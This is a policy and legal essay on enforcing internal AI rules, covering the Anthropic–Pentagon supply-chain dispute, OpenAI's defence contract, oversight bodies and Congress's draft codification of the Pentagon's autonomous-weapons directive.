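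Anthropic's rule was an internal policy too, and the company had already relaxed most of it for the military. On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published the safety policy that dropped its promise to pause. Neither side could count on the other's policies staying the same. A contract would have helped, because neither side can change an agreed term alone.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Lawfare reported at the time that no American company was known to have been designated under either. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and covers manipulation of a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

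The California court ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had dropped its central claim, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' opaque AI models. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. The court also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing the measures. It stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier.

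In April, however, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

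Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority opinion, which held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no off switch for Claude, but it shaped the model's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

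Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about supply chain security, since Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. The majority's reading could apply to almost any company that trains AI models, because all of them shape what their models will do.

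The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, since the 2010 law has a narrower definition. As a result, only one of the two designations stands. Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse predicted that day that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

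### NSPM-11 and the next contract

In NSPM-11, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into a rule for all national security agencies. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers subcontractors. One of the memorandum's policies bans companies from being able to disable, or "prevent use of", AI that agencies depend on.

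The memorandum does not mention usage policies, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets it as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, though the wording is arguable, because a written ban that a company cannot enforce by technical means may not count as an ability to prevent use.

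Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year when they need a supplier for national security. They must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, and cannot delegate the reporting. Breaking Defense linked the waiver provision to the NSA, which was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model despite the dispute.

Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought that if the government lost in court, it might use NSPM-11 to try again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, considered that a long shot. She saw the memorandum as preparation for future disputes and said much would depend on the clauses agencies wrote into individual contracts.

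### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the label against Anthropic. The extracts OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it has three red lines of its own: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

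The contract cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by date, "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", in requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its models must still meet the current standards even if the Pentagon later changes them.

That claim is stronger for testing than for human control. If a revised directive let the services skip realistic trials for small drones, OpenAI could argue that any drone using its models still needed them, because the contract names the 2023 version. The Pentagon might answer that the sentence in the contract only describes what the directive required at the time, but OpenAI would have a reasonable case.

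The clause on human control doesn't refer to a dated version of Pentagon policy. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon removed such a requirement from its policy, the clause would, on a natural reading, stop applying. It may cover little even now, since the 2023 directive has no general rule that a person must approve each strike. The published extract also doesn't mention senior review, so the dated reference might preserve the tests but not the two approvals.

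Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on providing its models only through the cloud, running its own safety filters and having security-cleared engineers work with the government. These arrangements should let it see some misuse, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI argues that a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because the model would have to run on the weapon itself. The argument is less convincing for headquarters software that assigns targets to drones over a network.

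OpenAI's filters are also hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. The Pentagon objected that a supplier might change or disable a model during a war, yet OpenAI kept the right to run and update filters on a live service. On paper, OpenAI has more control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had.

The Pentagon also accepted more limits on surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The tracking ban applies to intentional surveillance and is "consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon may think it adds little to existing law. Still, the Pentagon agreed to it a day before formally designating a company that had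 asked for something similar, so it cannot have objected to every written limit.

Outsiders have seen only the extracts of the contract that OpenAI released. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the company had not released the full contract and that one of its representatives denied any obligation to share the language. In September The Intercept (2026) described a government-released version of an earlier OpenAI contract that called for "minimal refusal rates" from the company's models. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said this was a draft and that they had not agreed to the phrase. A separate document suggests that they did agree to some expanded version of that contract on 6 February.

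Less is public about what Google and xAI accepted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on records about both companies that the outlet had to sue to obtain.

### When a supplier's rule binds its customer

A customer that signs a contract containing a supplier's internal policy has to follow that policy too. For about two years, this made Anthropic's bans more binding than an internal rule, because the Pentagon could not lawfully ignore them while it kept the contract. It is unknown whether the bans changed anything the military did. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and there is no public example of a project that the bans stopped.

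The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two bans when it had fewer alternatives. Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks. By February 2026 OpenAI was ready to sign, which made Anthropic easier to replace. Anthropic then regained some leverage with its Mythos model. By April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA had begun using Mythos, and senior White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Amodei. It is unclear whether the NSA had to accept the two bans.

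A supplier's rule is most likely to hold if its product is much better than the alternatives, or if its competitors insist on the same rule. The government can make competitors less likely to insist by penalizing suppliers that refuse its demands. An ordinary customer can only switch suppliers, but Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic. Henderson warned in her dissent that if Anthropic's replacement ever disagreed with the Pentagon, it too would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

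## Who can make an organisation follow its own rules?

Courts can sometimes make a government agency follow its own rules, but rules on military and intelligence AI are among the hardest to enforce in court. Most enforcement therefore falls to insiders such as inspectors general and military lawyers, and the leaders they are supposed to check can often dismiss them. A company can usually change or abandon its safety framework without breaking the law, though regulators or its own investors may take action against it if it lies about following it.

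### The Accardi principle

American courts can hold an agency to its own regulations until it changes them. This principle is named after Joseph Accardi, an Italian who entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He accepted that the government could deport him but applied to stay. The attorney general's own regulations required a Board of Immigration Appeals to decide such cases using its own judgement. Accardi alleged that before the board ruled, the attorney general had circulated a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, and that Accardi's name was on it.

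In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the attorney general could not "sidestep the Board or dictate its decision" while the regulations remained in force. The four dissenters argued that because the board was part of the attorney general's own office, courts should not stop him from influencing it. The majority gave Accardi only a chance to prove his claim and, if he succeeded, a new hearing. His claim failed in 1955, when the Court accepted a finding that the board's members had made up their own minds.

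The principle has helped others more. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the dismissal of the diplomat John Service because the secretary of state had not followed his department's regulations.

Two later cases narrowed the principle. In the first, a trucking company wanted temporary permission to carry military freight. The regulator's rules required eleven pieces of information from the customer, the Defense Department, whose statement did not fully supply two of them. The regulator granted permission anyway. Competitors sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). The Court held that an agency may relax procedural rules that exist mainly for its own use, unless this seriously harms the complaining party's case. The competitors had been able to file detailed objections despite the missing information.

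In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a tax inspector had secretly recorded a taxpayer who bribed him. For two of their meetings, the inspector's superiors had not obtained the Justice Department approval that the tax agency's manual required. The U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval and the taxpayer had not relied on the rule. It also worried that agencies might write "fewer and less protective regulations" if judges threw out evidence after every breach. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause suggests this worry is realistic, even though no court had tried to enforce the promise.

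There is a cost on the other side too. Mastrodimos (2023), writing about agencies that set themselves deadlines, argues that they do so partly to entrench their policies and partly to convince companies that they will enforce the rules. Neither works well if everyone knows the agency can ignore the deadline. (Mastrodimos nevertheless thinks that courts are wrong to use *Accardi* to enforce such deadlines.)

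Directive 3000.09 is a poor fit for what remains of the principle, because the senior review it requires exists to help the Pentagon manage risk and gives no individual a hearing or a benefit to claim. Someone who lost a government payment because of an AI system, and never got the human review described in M-25-21, would have a stronger case.

### Clauses that deny any rights

M-25-21 is a memorandum, though, and courts disagree about whether *Accardi* covers such documents. An appeals court held in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985) that agencies' duty to follow their own rules is not limited to formal regulations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held in *Alex Zalaya Orellana v. Pamela Bondi* (2025) that the principle generally does not cover internal memoranda, at least if the agency neither designed them to protect individual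 rights nor intended them to have the force of law.

Agencies also add a standard clause to deter lawsuits. Under one such clause, ICE's directive on holding cells "may not be relied upon to create any right or benefit" that a court could enforce. The directive limited stays to 12 hours, barring exceptional circumstances. In February 2025 an ICE official waived the limit for the Baltimore office, and in June she allowed up to 72 hours nationwide.

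Detainees in Baltimore sued in May. In December, the judge let their main challenge to the waiver proceed, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *D.N.N, et al. v. Jeremy Bacon, et al* (2025). ICE had argued that it could not have broken the directive because it had waived the relevant part. The judge was not persuaded, since the detainees were challenging the waiver itself. That reasoning could matter for AI rules, many of which allow waivers. She also did not treat the standard clause as decisive. In an earlier dispute, summarised in Midpage's *Damus v. Nielsen*, a judge had enforced an immigration directive despite a similar clause, after the government's lawyers acknowledged in court that the directive was binding.

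Meanwhile, a second group of detainees was suing in California. That court ordered better conditions but at first left the waiver in place, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE waives the 12 hour holding cell limit*. The judge struck down the nationwide waiver in June 2026, AILA's *Federal Judge Bars ICE from Conducting Most Courthouse Arrests* (2026) reports. By then the waiver, which ICE had issued for one year, had almost expired.

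A written rule can even help an agency defend itself. When people challenged warrantless immigration arrests in Washington, the Department of Homeland Security cited a 2022 directive telling agents to consider whether a person was likely to escape. Judge Beryl Howell found that actual practice differed from the directive and ordered the department to stop, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Confirms What We Already Knew* (2025). The ACLU of D.C. says the court later recognised that the administration had violated her order.

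### Standing, secrecy and deference

Unlike a detainee, who knows how long he has been held, a traveller flagged by an intelligence agency's software may never find out, and so could struggle to show standing, which means a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing, because they could not show that interception was certainly impending.

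Better evidence may not be enough. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, produced evidence that the NSA was copying some of its internet traffic, but an appeals court dismissed its lawsuit in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

Judges also tend to defer to the executive on military matters, as the appeals court in Washington did when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. They normally presume that officials act properly. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* collects rulings that may weaken this presumption, including several in which judges found that agencies had disobeyed court orders. Even a more sceptical judge, however, cannot rule in favour of someone who has no standing to sue.

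### Inspectors general

An inspector general can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue, and can often read secret files. To be useful, the office needs full access to records and a head who does not fear dismissal. It also needs someone to act on its findings, because it can only make recommendations.

In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had broken a department instruction by using the Signal messaging app on his personal phone to share details of planned strikes in Yemen. The inquiry took eight months. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and called the result a "total exoneration". Although the breach was well documented, Hegseth, who ran the department, faced no known penalty.

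Trump had dismissed the Pentagon's previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* treats the dismissals as part of a wider attack on these watchdogs. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were illegal because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate anyone, since he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

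The offices kept working after the dismissals. An acting head oversaw the Signal report, and the critical audits of AI at the Agriculture Department, the VA and the SBA all came from offices that had lost their leaders. Inquiries that a cautious successor decides not to open are much harder to detect.

### Congress

Legislative committees can demand documents, question officials and withhold money. To use these powers, they need to know that something is wrong, and the majority has to be willing to embarrass the administration, which is less likely when they belong to the same party.

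Even a clear funding condition may need a court to enforce it. Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its regular funding to keep lawmakers out of immigration detention sites. The department's secretary, Kristi Noem, restricted visits anyway, and more than a dozen House Democrats joined a lawsuit. The Washington Examiner's *Biden judge blocks Noem from banning lawmaker visits at ICE detention sites* reports that the court blocked a restriction, Noem reimposed it, and the judge then issued a temporary order in the lawmakers' favour.

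Congress tried a more targeted method in its defence bill for 2026. It held back a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the defence committees unedited videos of its attacks on suspected drug boats and some overdue reports. The committees could do the same if the Pentagon failed to deliver its yearly report on autonomous weapons. They would find it harder to punish the Pentagon for an incomplete report, because they might not know what was missing.

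### Lawyers and staff

Department lawyers can act earlier than anyone else, because officials often want legal approval before they go ahead. But the lawyers have influence only if officials ask them in time and cannot easily find a more agreeable opinion. In November 2025 NBC News reported that the top lawyer at the command responsible for the boat attacks had doubted their legality, and that more senior officials had overruled him.

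In February 2025 Hegseth had dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". The dismissals evidently did not silence every military lawyer, since the one at the command objected months later, but they may have made others more careful about what they put in writing. That matters for Directive 3000.09, which requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon, because outsiders cannot tell whether a lawyer who approved a weapon was confident in that judgment or nervous about objecting.

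Other staff can refuse to take part or report a breach. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but an order to skip a review that the deputy secretary can waive would seldom be clearly unlawful. Reporting is more realistic, but the employee needs a channel that can handle classified information, and protection by someone outside their chain of command.

In August 2025 Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, complained that colleagues had copied a database covering most Americans to a cloud server without proper security oversight. He left within days, saying the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job.

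The board that hears federal employees' appeals has become less independent. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without giving a reason (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Ordinary staff have done better in court. In October a judge rejected the administration's claim that the president's constitutional powers let him dismiss career employees despite civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar case (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Chuzi (2026) argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that these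 rulings matter for other career staff who received similar dismissal letters, some of whom he represents. Even so, the right to sue after being dismissed gives employees little reason to risk their jobs.

### Inside a company

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, but they need good information and enough support to make the decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

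Shareholders can sue directors who ignore a serious risk. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders argued that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who receive regular risk reports would be much harder to sue on this theory, even if they responded badly to the reports.

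Anthropic's independent trustees can choose most of its directors, but there seems to be no public case of them opposing a release. State officials have used their powers more visibly. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing its restructuring. The commitments allow a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to stop a release.

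Employees' main way to hold a company to its rules is publicity. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement within about a week, far faster than a lawsuit could have forced it to. Publicity worked because the practice was easy to understand and embarrassed a company that was competing for staff. A skipped test or a weak classifier would be harder to explain to the public, and an employee might have to reveal trade secrets to prove that either existed.

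### When a public promise is false

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices. It accused the web host GoDaddy of having poor security since 2018 and misleading customers about it. The resulting order took effect in May 2025, years after the first of several breaches. GoDaddy had to build a proper security programme but paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies also applies to the FTC, so a president could dismiss commissioners who pursued a company he favoured.

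Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, alleging among other things that its website described security practices it did not follow. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed the claim about the website to continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

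Investors who have lost money can bring their own lawsuits. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and buyers could sue over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

These laws punish false statements, and a company that sincerely promises to pause but later changes its mind has not necessarily made one. Cautious wording also protects companies, so Anthropic's move from stating commitments to stating plans and expectations probably reduced its legal risk as well as making the policy more candid.

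### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are asking the court to halt development of the most advanced models, using California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups list five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

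The groups begin with the Hugging Face break-in and company leaders' warnings, rather than a breach of a safety framework. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

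No court had ruled and no company had responded when Bot Mutiny wrote about the case on 13 November, and no ruling appears to have followed by 5 December. The groups face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property, and a judge may hesitate to stop an entire industry because of what might happen. If the groups won, companies would have a reason to publish less, because their frankest statements about risk could become evidence against them.

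### One breach in two organisations

Suppose a drone programme adds an autonomous attack mode in a software update and sends it to combat units without senior review, and the manager records the update as a minor fix. Suppose also that an AI company skips a biological test that its safety framework requires, releases the model, and claims in the published system card that all required tests are complete. The timings below are rough estimates, based where possible on the real cases.

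| Time since the breach | Drone programme | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Engineers and operators know what the update does; a commander or the programme's lawyer could get it withdrawn | The testing team knows; the chief executive could withdraw the model within hours |
| Up to three months | An engineer could go to the inspector general or a defence committee | An employee could complain to a director; outside testers might find the danger themselves |
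| Three months to a year | The inspector general could report; the yearly report to Congress would help only if the Pentagon counted the update as an autonomous weapon | A reviewer checking the company's procedures could find the missing test |
| More than a year | A lawsuit would probably fail, since victims abroad would not know which mode the drone was in and the evidence would be secret | The FTC or investors could act on the false system card |

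In both organisations, the people who could act within days work for whoever broke the rule. Delay also makes it easier for each organisation to return to compliance. The deputy secretary could waive the review for urgent military need, and the company could replace the model with a newer one it had tested properly.

Outsiders have a better chance against the company, because it published a false statement that they can compare with the facts. If the company had admitted in the system card that it skipped the test, the FTC would probably have no case, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

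## What changes when an internal rule becomes law?

When a legislature codifies an internal rule, the organisation that wrote it can no longer repeal it alone, though the rule does not necessarily become stricter. So far Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report on Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed putting much of the directive's review into law, but Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by 5 December. California and the European Union already require AI companies to follow safety frameworks, although the companies still write most of what the frameworks contain.

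### The duty to report

Congress added the reporting duties in three successive defence acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees on any change to the directive and explain the change. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires the yearly reports on approvals and deployments. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act extends the reporting duties to waivers. The 2026 act cleared the Senate by 77 votes to 20, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025).

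Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, each waiver notice must describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports. The notice requirement extends to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renumbering the rule.

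A deputy secretary who waives a review must therefore put a duration in writing, which the directive does not require. But Congress set no maximum duration and gave itself no power to veto a waiver. The notice goes to the committees, not the public. The duty to notify also doesn't cover exemptions, so a service that decides its drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review does not have to send a waiver notice.

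### What the Senate committee would write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The Arms Control Association traces the language on autonomous weapons largely to a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee says in its summary that the draft "codifies in statute" the Pentagon's review process. But the full text, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would change that process a good deal, mainly through section 1647.

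| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three top officials at each stage | The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Checklist | Fourteen items | Ten items, plus separate testing rules |
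| Length of approval | Until the weapon substantially changes | Three years, shared with substantially similar variants |
| Targeting software | Probably outside the rule unless it is part of a weapon | Covered if it supports lethal targeting |
| Lifting the rule | Deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need | No waiver clause, but a broad clause on crises and war |
| Malfunctions | The service that owns the weapon monitors it | A central repository also collects failures and near misses |
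| Nuclear launch | Separate policy | AI may not make the decision |

The change in reviewers matters most. The directive's process is demanding in large part because three senior officials must sign, and the under secretary for policy, who now takes part in both approvals, would lose that role. The secretary could instead designate anyone, including an official whose main job is to field weapons quickly. The drafting also looks hurried, since the clause on the department's working group still refers to the under secretary for acquisition reviewing weapons before deployment, but the clause on the review itself omits that official.

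Other parts are stricter than the directive. Services would need approval before building prototypes, and approvals would expire. Weapons the Pentagon had exempted under the directive would also need review, unless a new exception applied. Software that helps officers confirm a target or decide whether to attack would need review even if it ran at a headquarters. That would answer much of the argument over whether such software counts as a weapon.

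The incident repository could be the most useful addition. It would record cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The Pentagon would model it on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable, and operators could raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Investigators would have some of the records now missing from the public debate, though the text does not require the Pentagon to publish any of them.

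The draft also turns most of the department's AI principles into legal duties, but it changes one of them. The principle of equity asks for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, whereas the draft requires "deliberate steps to ensure accuracy". Accuracy is easier to measure than bias, but a system can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people.

### Gaps in the draft

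The Army drone that searches a square on a map for mobile missile launchers needs senior review under the directive because the soldier has chosen only a general class of target. The Senate draft uses the same basic definition of an autonomous weapon, but adds that a weapon does not qualify solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a "target class" that an operator designated. The Army could argue that its drone needs no review under the draft because missile launchers are a target class.

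That argument should probably fail, although a service that wanted to avoid review could cite the text to support it. Terminal guidance normally means steering in the last part of a flight, but this drone first searches an area and chooses among what it finds. A separate exception covers guidance towards an individually designated target, and Congress would have had little need for it if the definition already left out whole classes.

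The draft's exceptions would also exempt weapons from more requirements than the directive's exceptions do. Under the directive, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles already skip senior review but must still meet design and testing rules. Section 1647 would exempt them from the statutory versions of those rules as well, so they would have to meet only the requirements the Pentagon chose to keep in its directive.

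The clause on crises may be the largest gap. Under it, nothing in the section should be read as preventing the rapid deployment of AI-based weapons in "a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. A lawyer could argue that this only guides interpretation and does not cancel the review. But the draft does not define a crisis, and the United States was already at war with Iran when the committee wrote it. An official who relied on the clause might not sign anything or tell Congress, as a deputy secretary must when waiving the directive's review.

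The same clause describes the section as "temporary in nature", meant to last until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no expiry date, so the rules would stay in force until Congress repealed them, but the "temporary" wording gives future officials an argument for reading them narrowly.

The ban on nuclear use covers the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the ban would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The ban also does not mention AI that feeds information to the president, whereas Biden's 2024 framework covered actions critical to informing the president's decision.

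The draft's ban on monitoring people in the United States is even weaker, because it excludes activities that follow applicable law. Anthropic had complained that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The draft also says that the section's requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI for lethal targeting. Read literally, this could exempt ordinary surveillance software from the surveillance ban. A court would probably try to avoid a reading that left the ban with so little effect, but it could rule on the question only if a plaintiff had standing to sue.

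### The phrase that Congress would leave open

The directive has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", and section 1647 would not really define it either. The draft sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to human life or safety if they fail. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The levels determine how much testing a weapon needs, but not how much a commander must know or decide before using it.

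The draft lists features that weapons should have. Operators should be able to supervise the weapon, stop an attack and take manual control if an enemy jams it. The weapon should explain its status and record how it selected targets. All of this applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can recall after launch, would probably pass because its designers gave it no link for intervening.

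The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced two days before the committee finished its work, takes a stricter approach. It would require the Pentagon to identify, for each attack or class of attacks, a commander who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. Three senior officials would still have to verify a weapon before development. The bill would also restore and extend a rule that the Pentagon dropped in 2023, so that an uncrewed weapon could not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator.

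Schiff's bill would restrain the military more, but it would also have greater drawbacks. Militaries build autonomous weapons largely because an enemy may jam communications, and the bill would stop uncrewed weapons from picking new targets when that happened. The bill also leaves "control" undefined. Still, a named commander would find it harder to blame the software, and an investigator would know whom to question.

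Congress may reasonably want to leave some of this to the Pentagon, since a statutory minimum time for each decision could be absurd for missile defence. Congress could instead require the department to define the phrase for each kind of weapon and publish the definitions. Section 1647 would leave that choice to the department, although *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists another section of the Senate bill, 1653, that is meant to ensure human oversight.

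### What a weak statute would still protect

Even with these gaps, codification would take some decisions away from Pentagon officials. The Barrier Removal Board could not lift the review, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. Hegseth has told the operational test office to do only what the law requires, and section 1647 would make that office, or someone its director designates, responsible by law for ensuring that the weapons the section covers work in realistic conditions.

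The law would also set a minimum for any Pentagon revision of the directive. Officials could add requirements or remove those that Congress had not copied into the statute, but they could not abolish the review. Because the draft is less strict than the directive about who reviews a weapon, the Pentagon could cite the statute as a reason to drop two of the three signatures the directive requires.

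### Where the bill stands

The House took a much lighter approach. According to Field's comparison, its bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and order the Pentagon to review its own policies on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting. It would not codify the directive's review. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

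The bills ran into trouble in both chambers for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Most Democrats opposed them because of the war in Iran, and the House planned to attach a disputed measure on voter identification. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against.

No agreed final text appears to be public. Congress finished the previous year's act only in mid-December, so the delay does not mean the bill has failed. But a compromise could keep the Senate's review, replace it with the House's study or drop both.

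### The interrogation manual

After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Congress made the Army's interrogation manual binding by passing the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. The act barred interrogators from using any technique on people in the Pentagon's custody unless the manual authorised and listed it. An interrogator could no longer argue that an unlisted technique was permissible because it fell short of torture.

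The act made the manual binding but left the Army to decide what it said. The Army replaced the manual in September 2006, less than a year after the act passed. The new version expressly banned waterboarding, forced nudity and the use of dogs, and added a technique for separating some detainees from others. Critics objected that this technique could involve long isolation and as little as four hours' sleep a day.

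The 2005 rule also did not cover prisoners held in the CIA's own facilities. Congress passed a bill to extend the rule to the agency, but President George W. Bush vetoed it in 2008. President Obama imposed the manual on the CIA by executive order in January 2009, and Congress wrote that wider coverage into the defence act for fiscal 2016. That act named the current manual, required regular reviews to ensure that its techniques did not involve force or the threat of force, and made the Pentagon publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

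This precedent suggests two ways to strengthen a law on autonomous weapons. Congress could require public notice before the Pentagon changes the directive, instead of a private briefing afterwards. It could also name the version of the directive it wants to preserve. Schiff's bill does both for the Pentagon's AI principles, citing them as they stood on 1 January 2025.

The manual was easier to codify, however, because it worked as a closed list. A lawyer could look up whether it allowed a technique. No such list exists for human judgment, so people would still argue about what the directive's phrase requires even if it were binding.

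### Laws that make companies follow their frameworks

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe another provision of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its AI models but sets no performance thresholds. They compare it to the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which also require companies to have a safety framework but let the companies decide most of what it contains.

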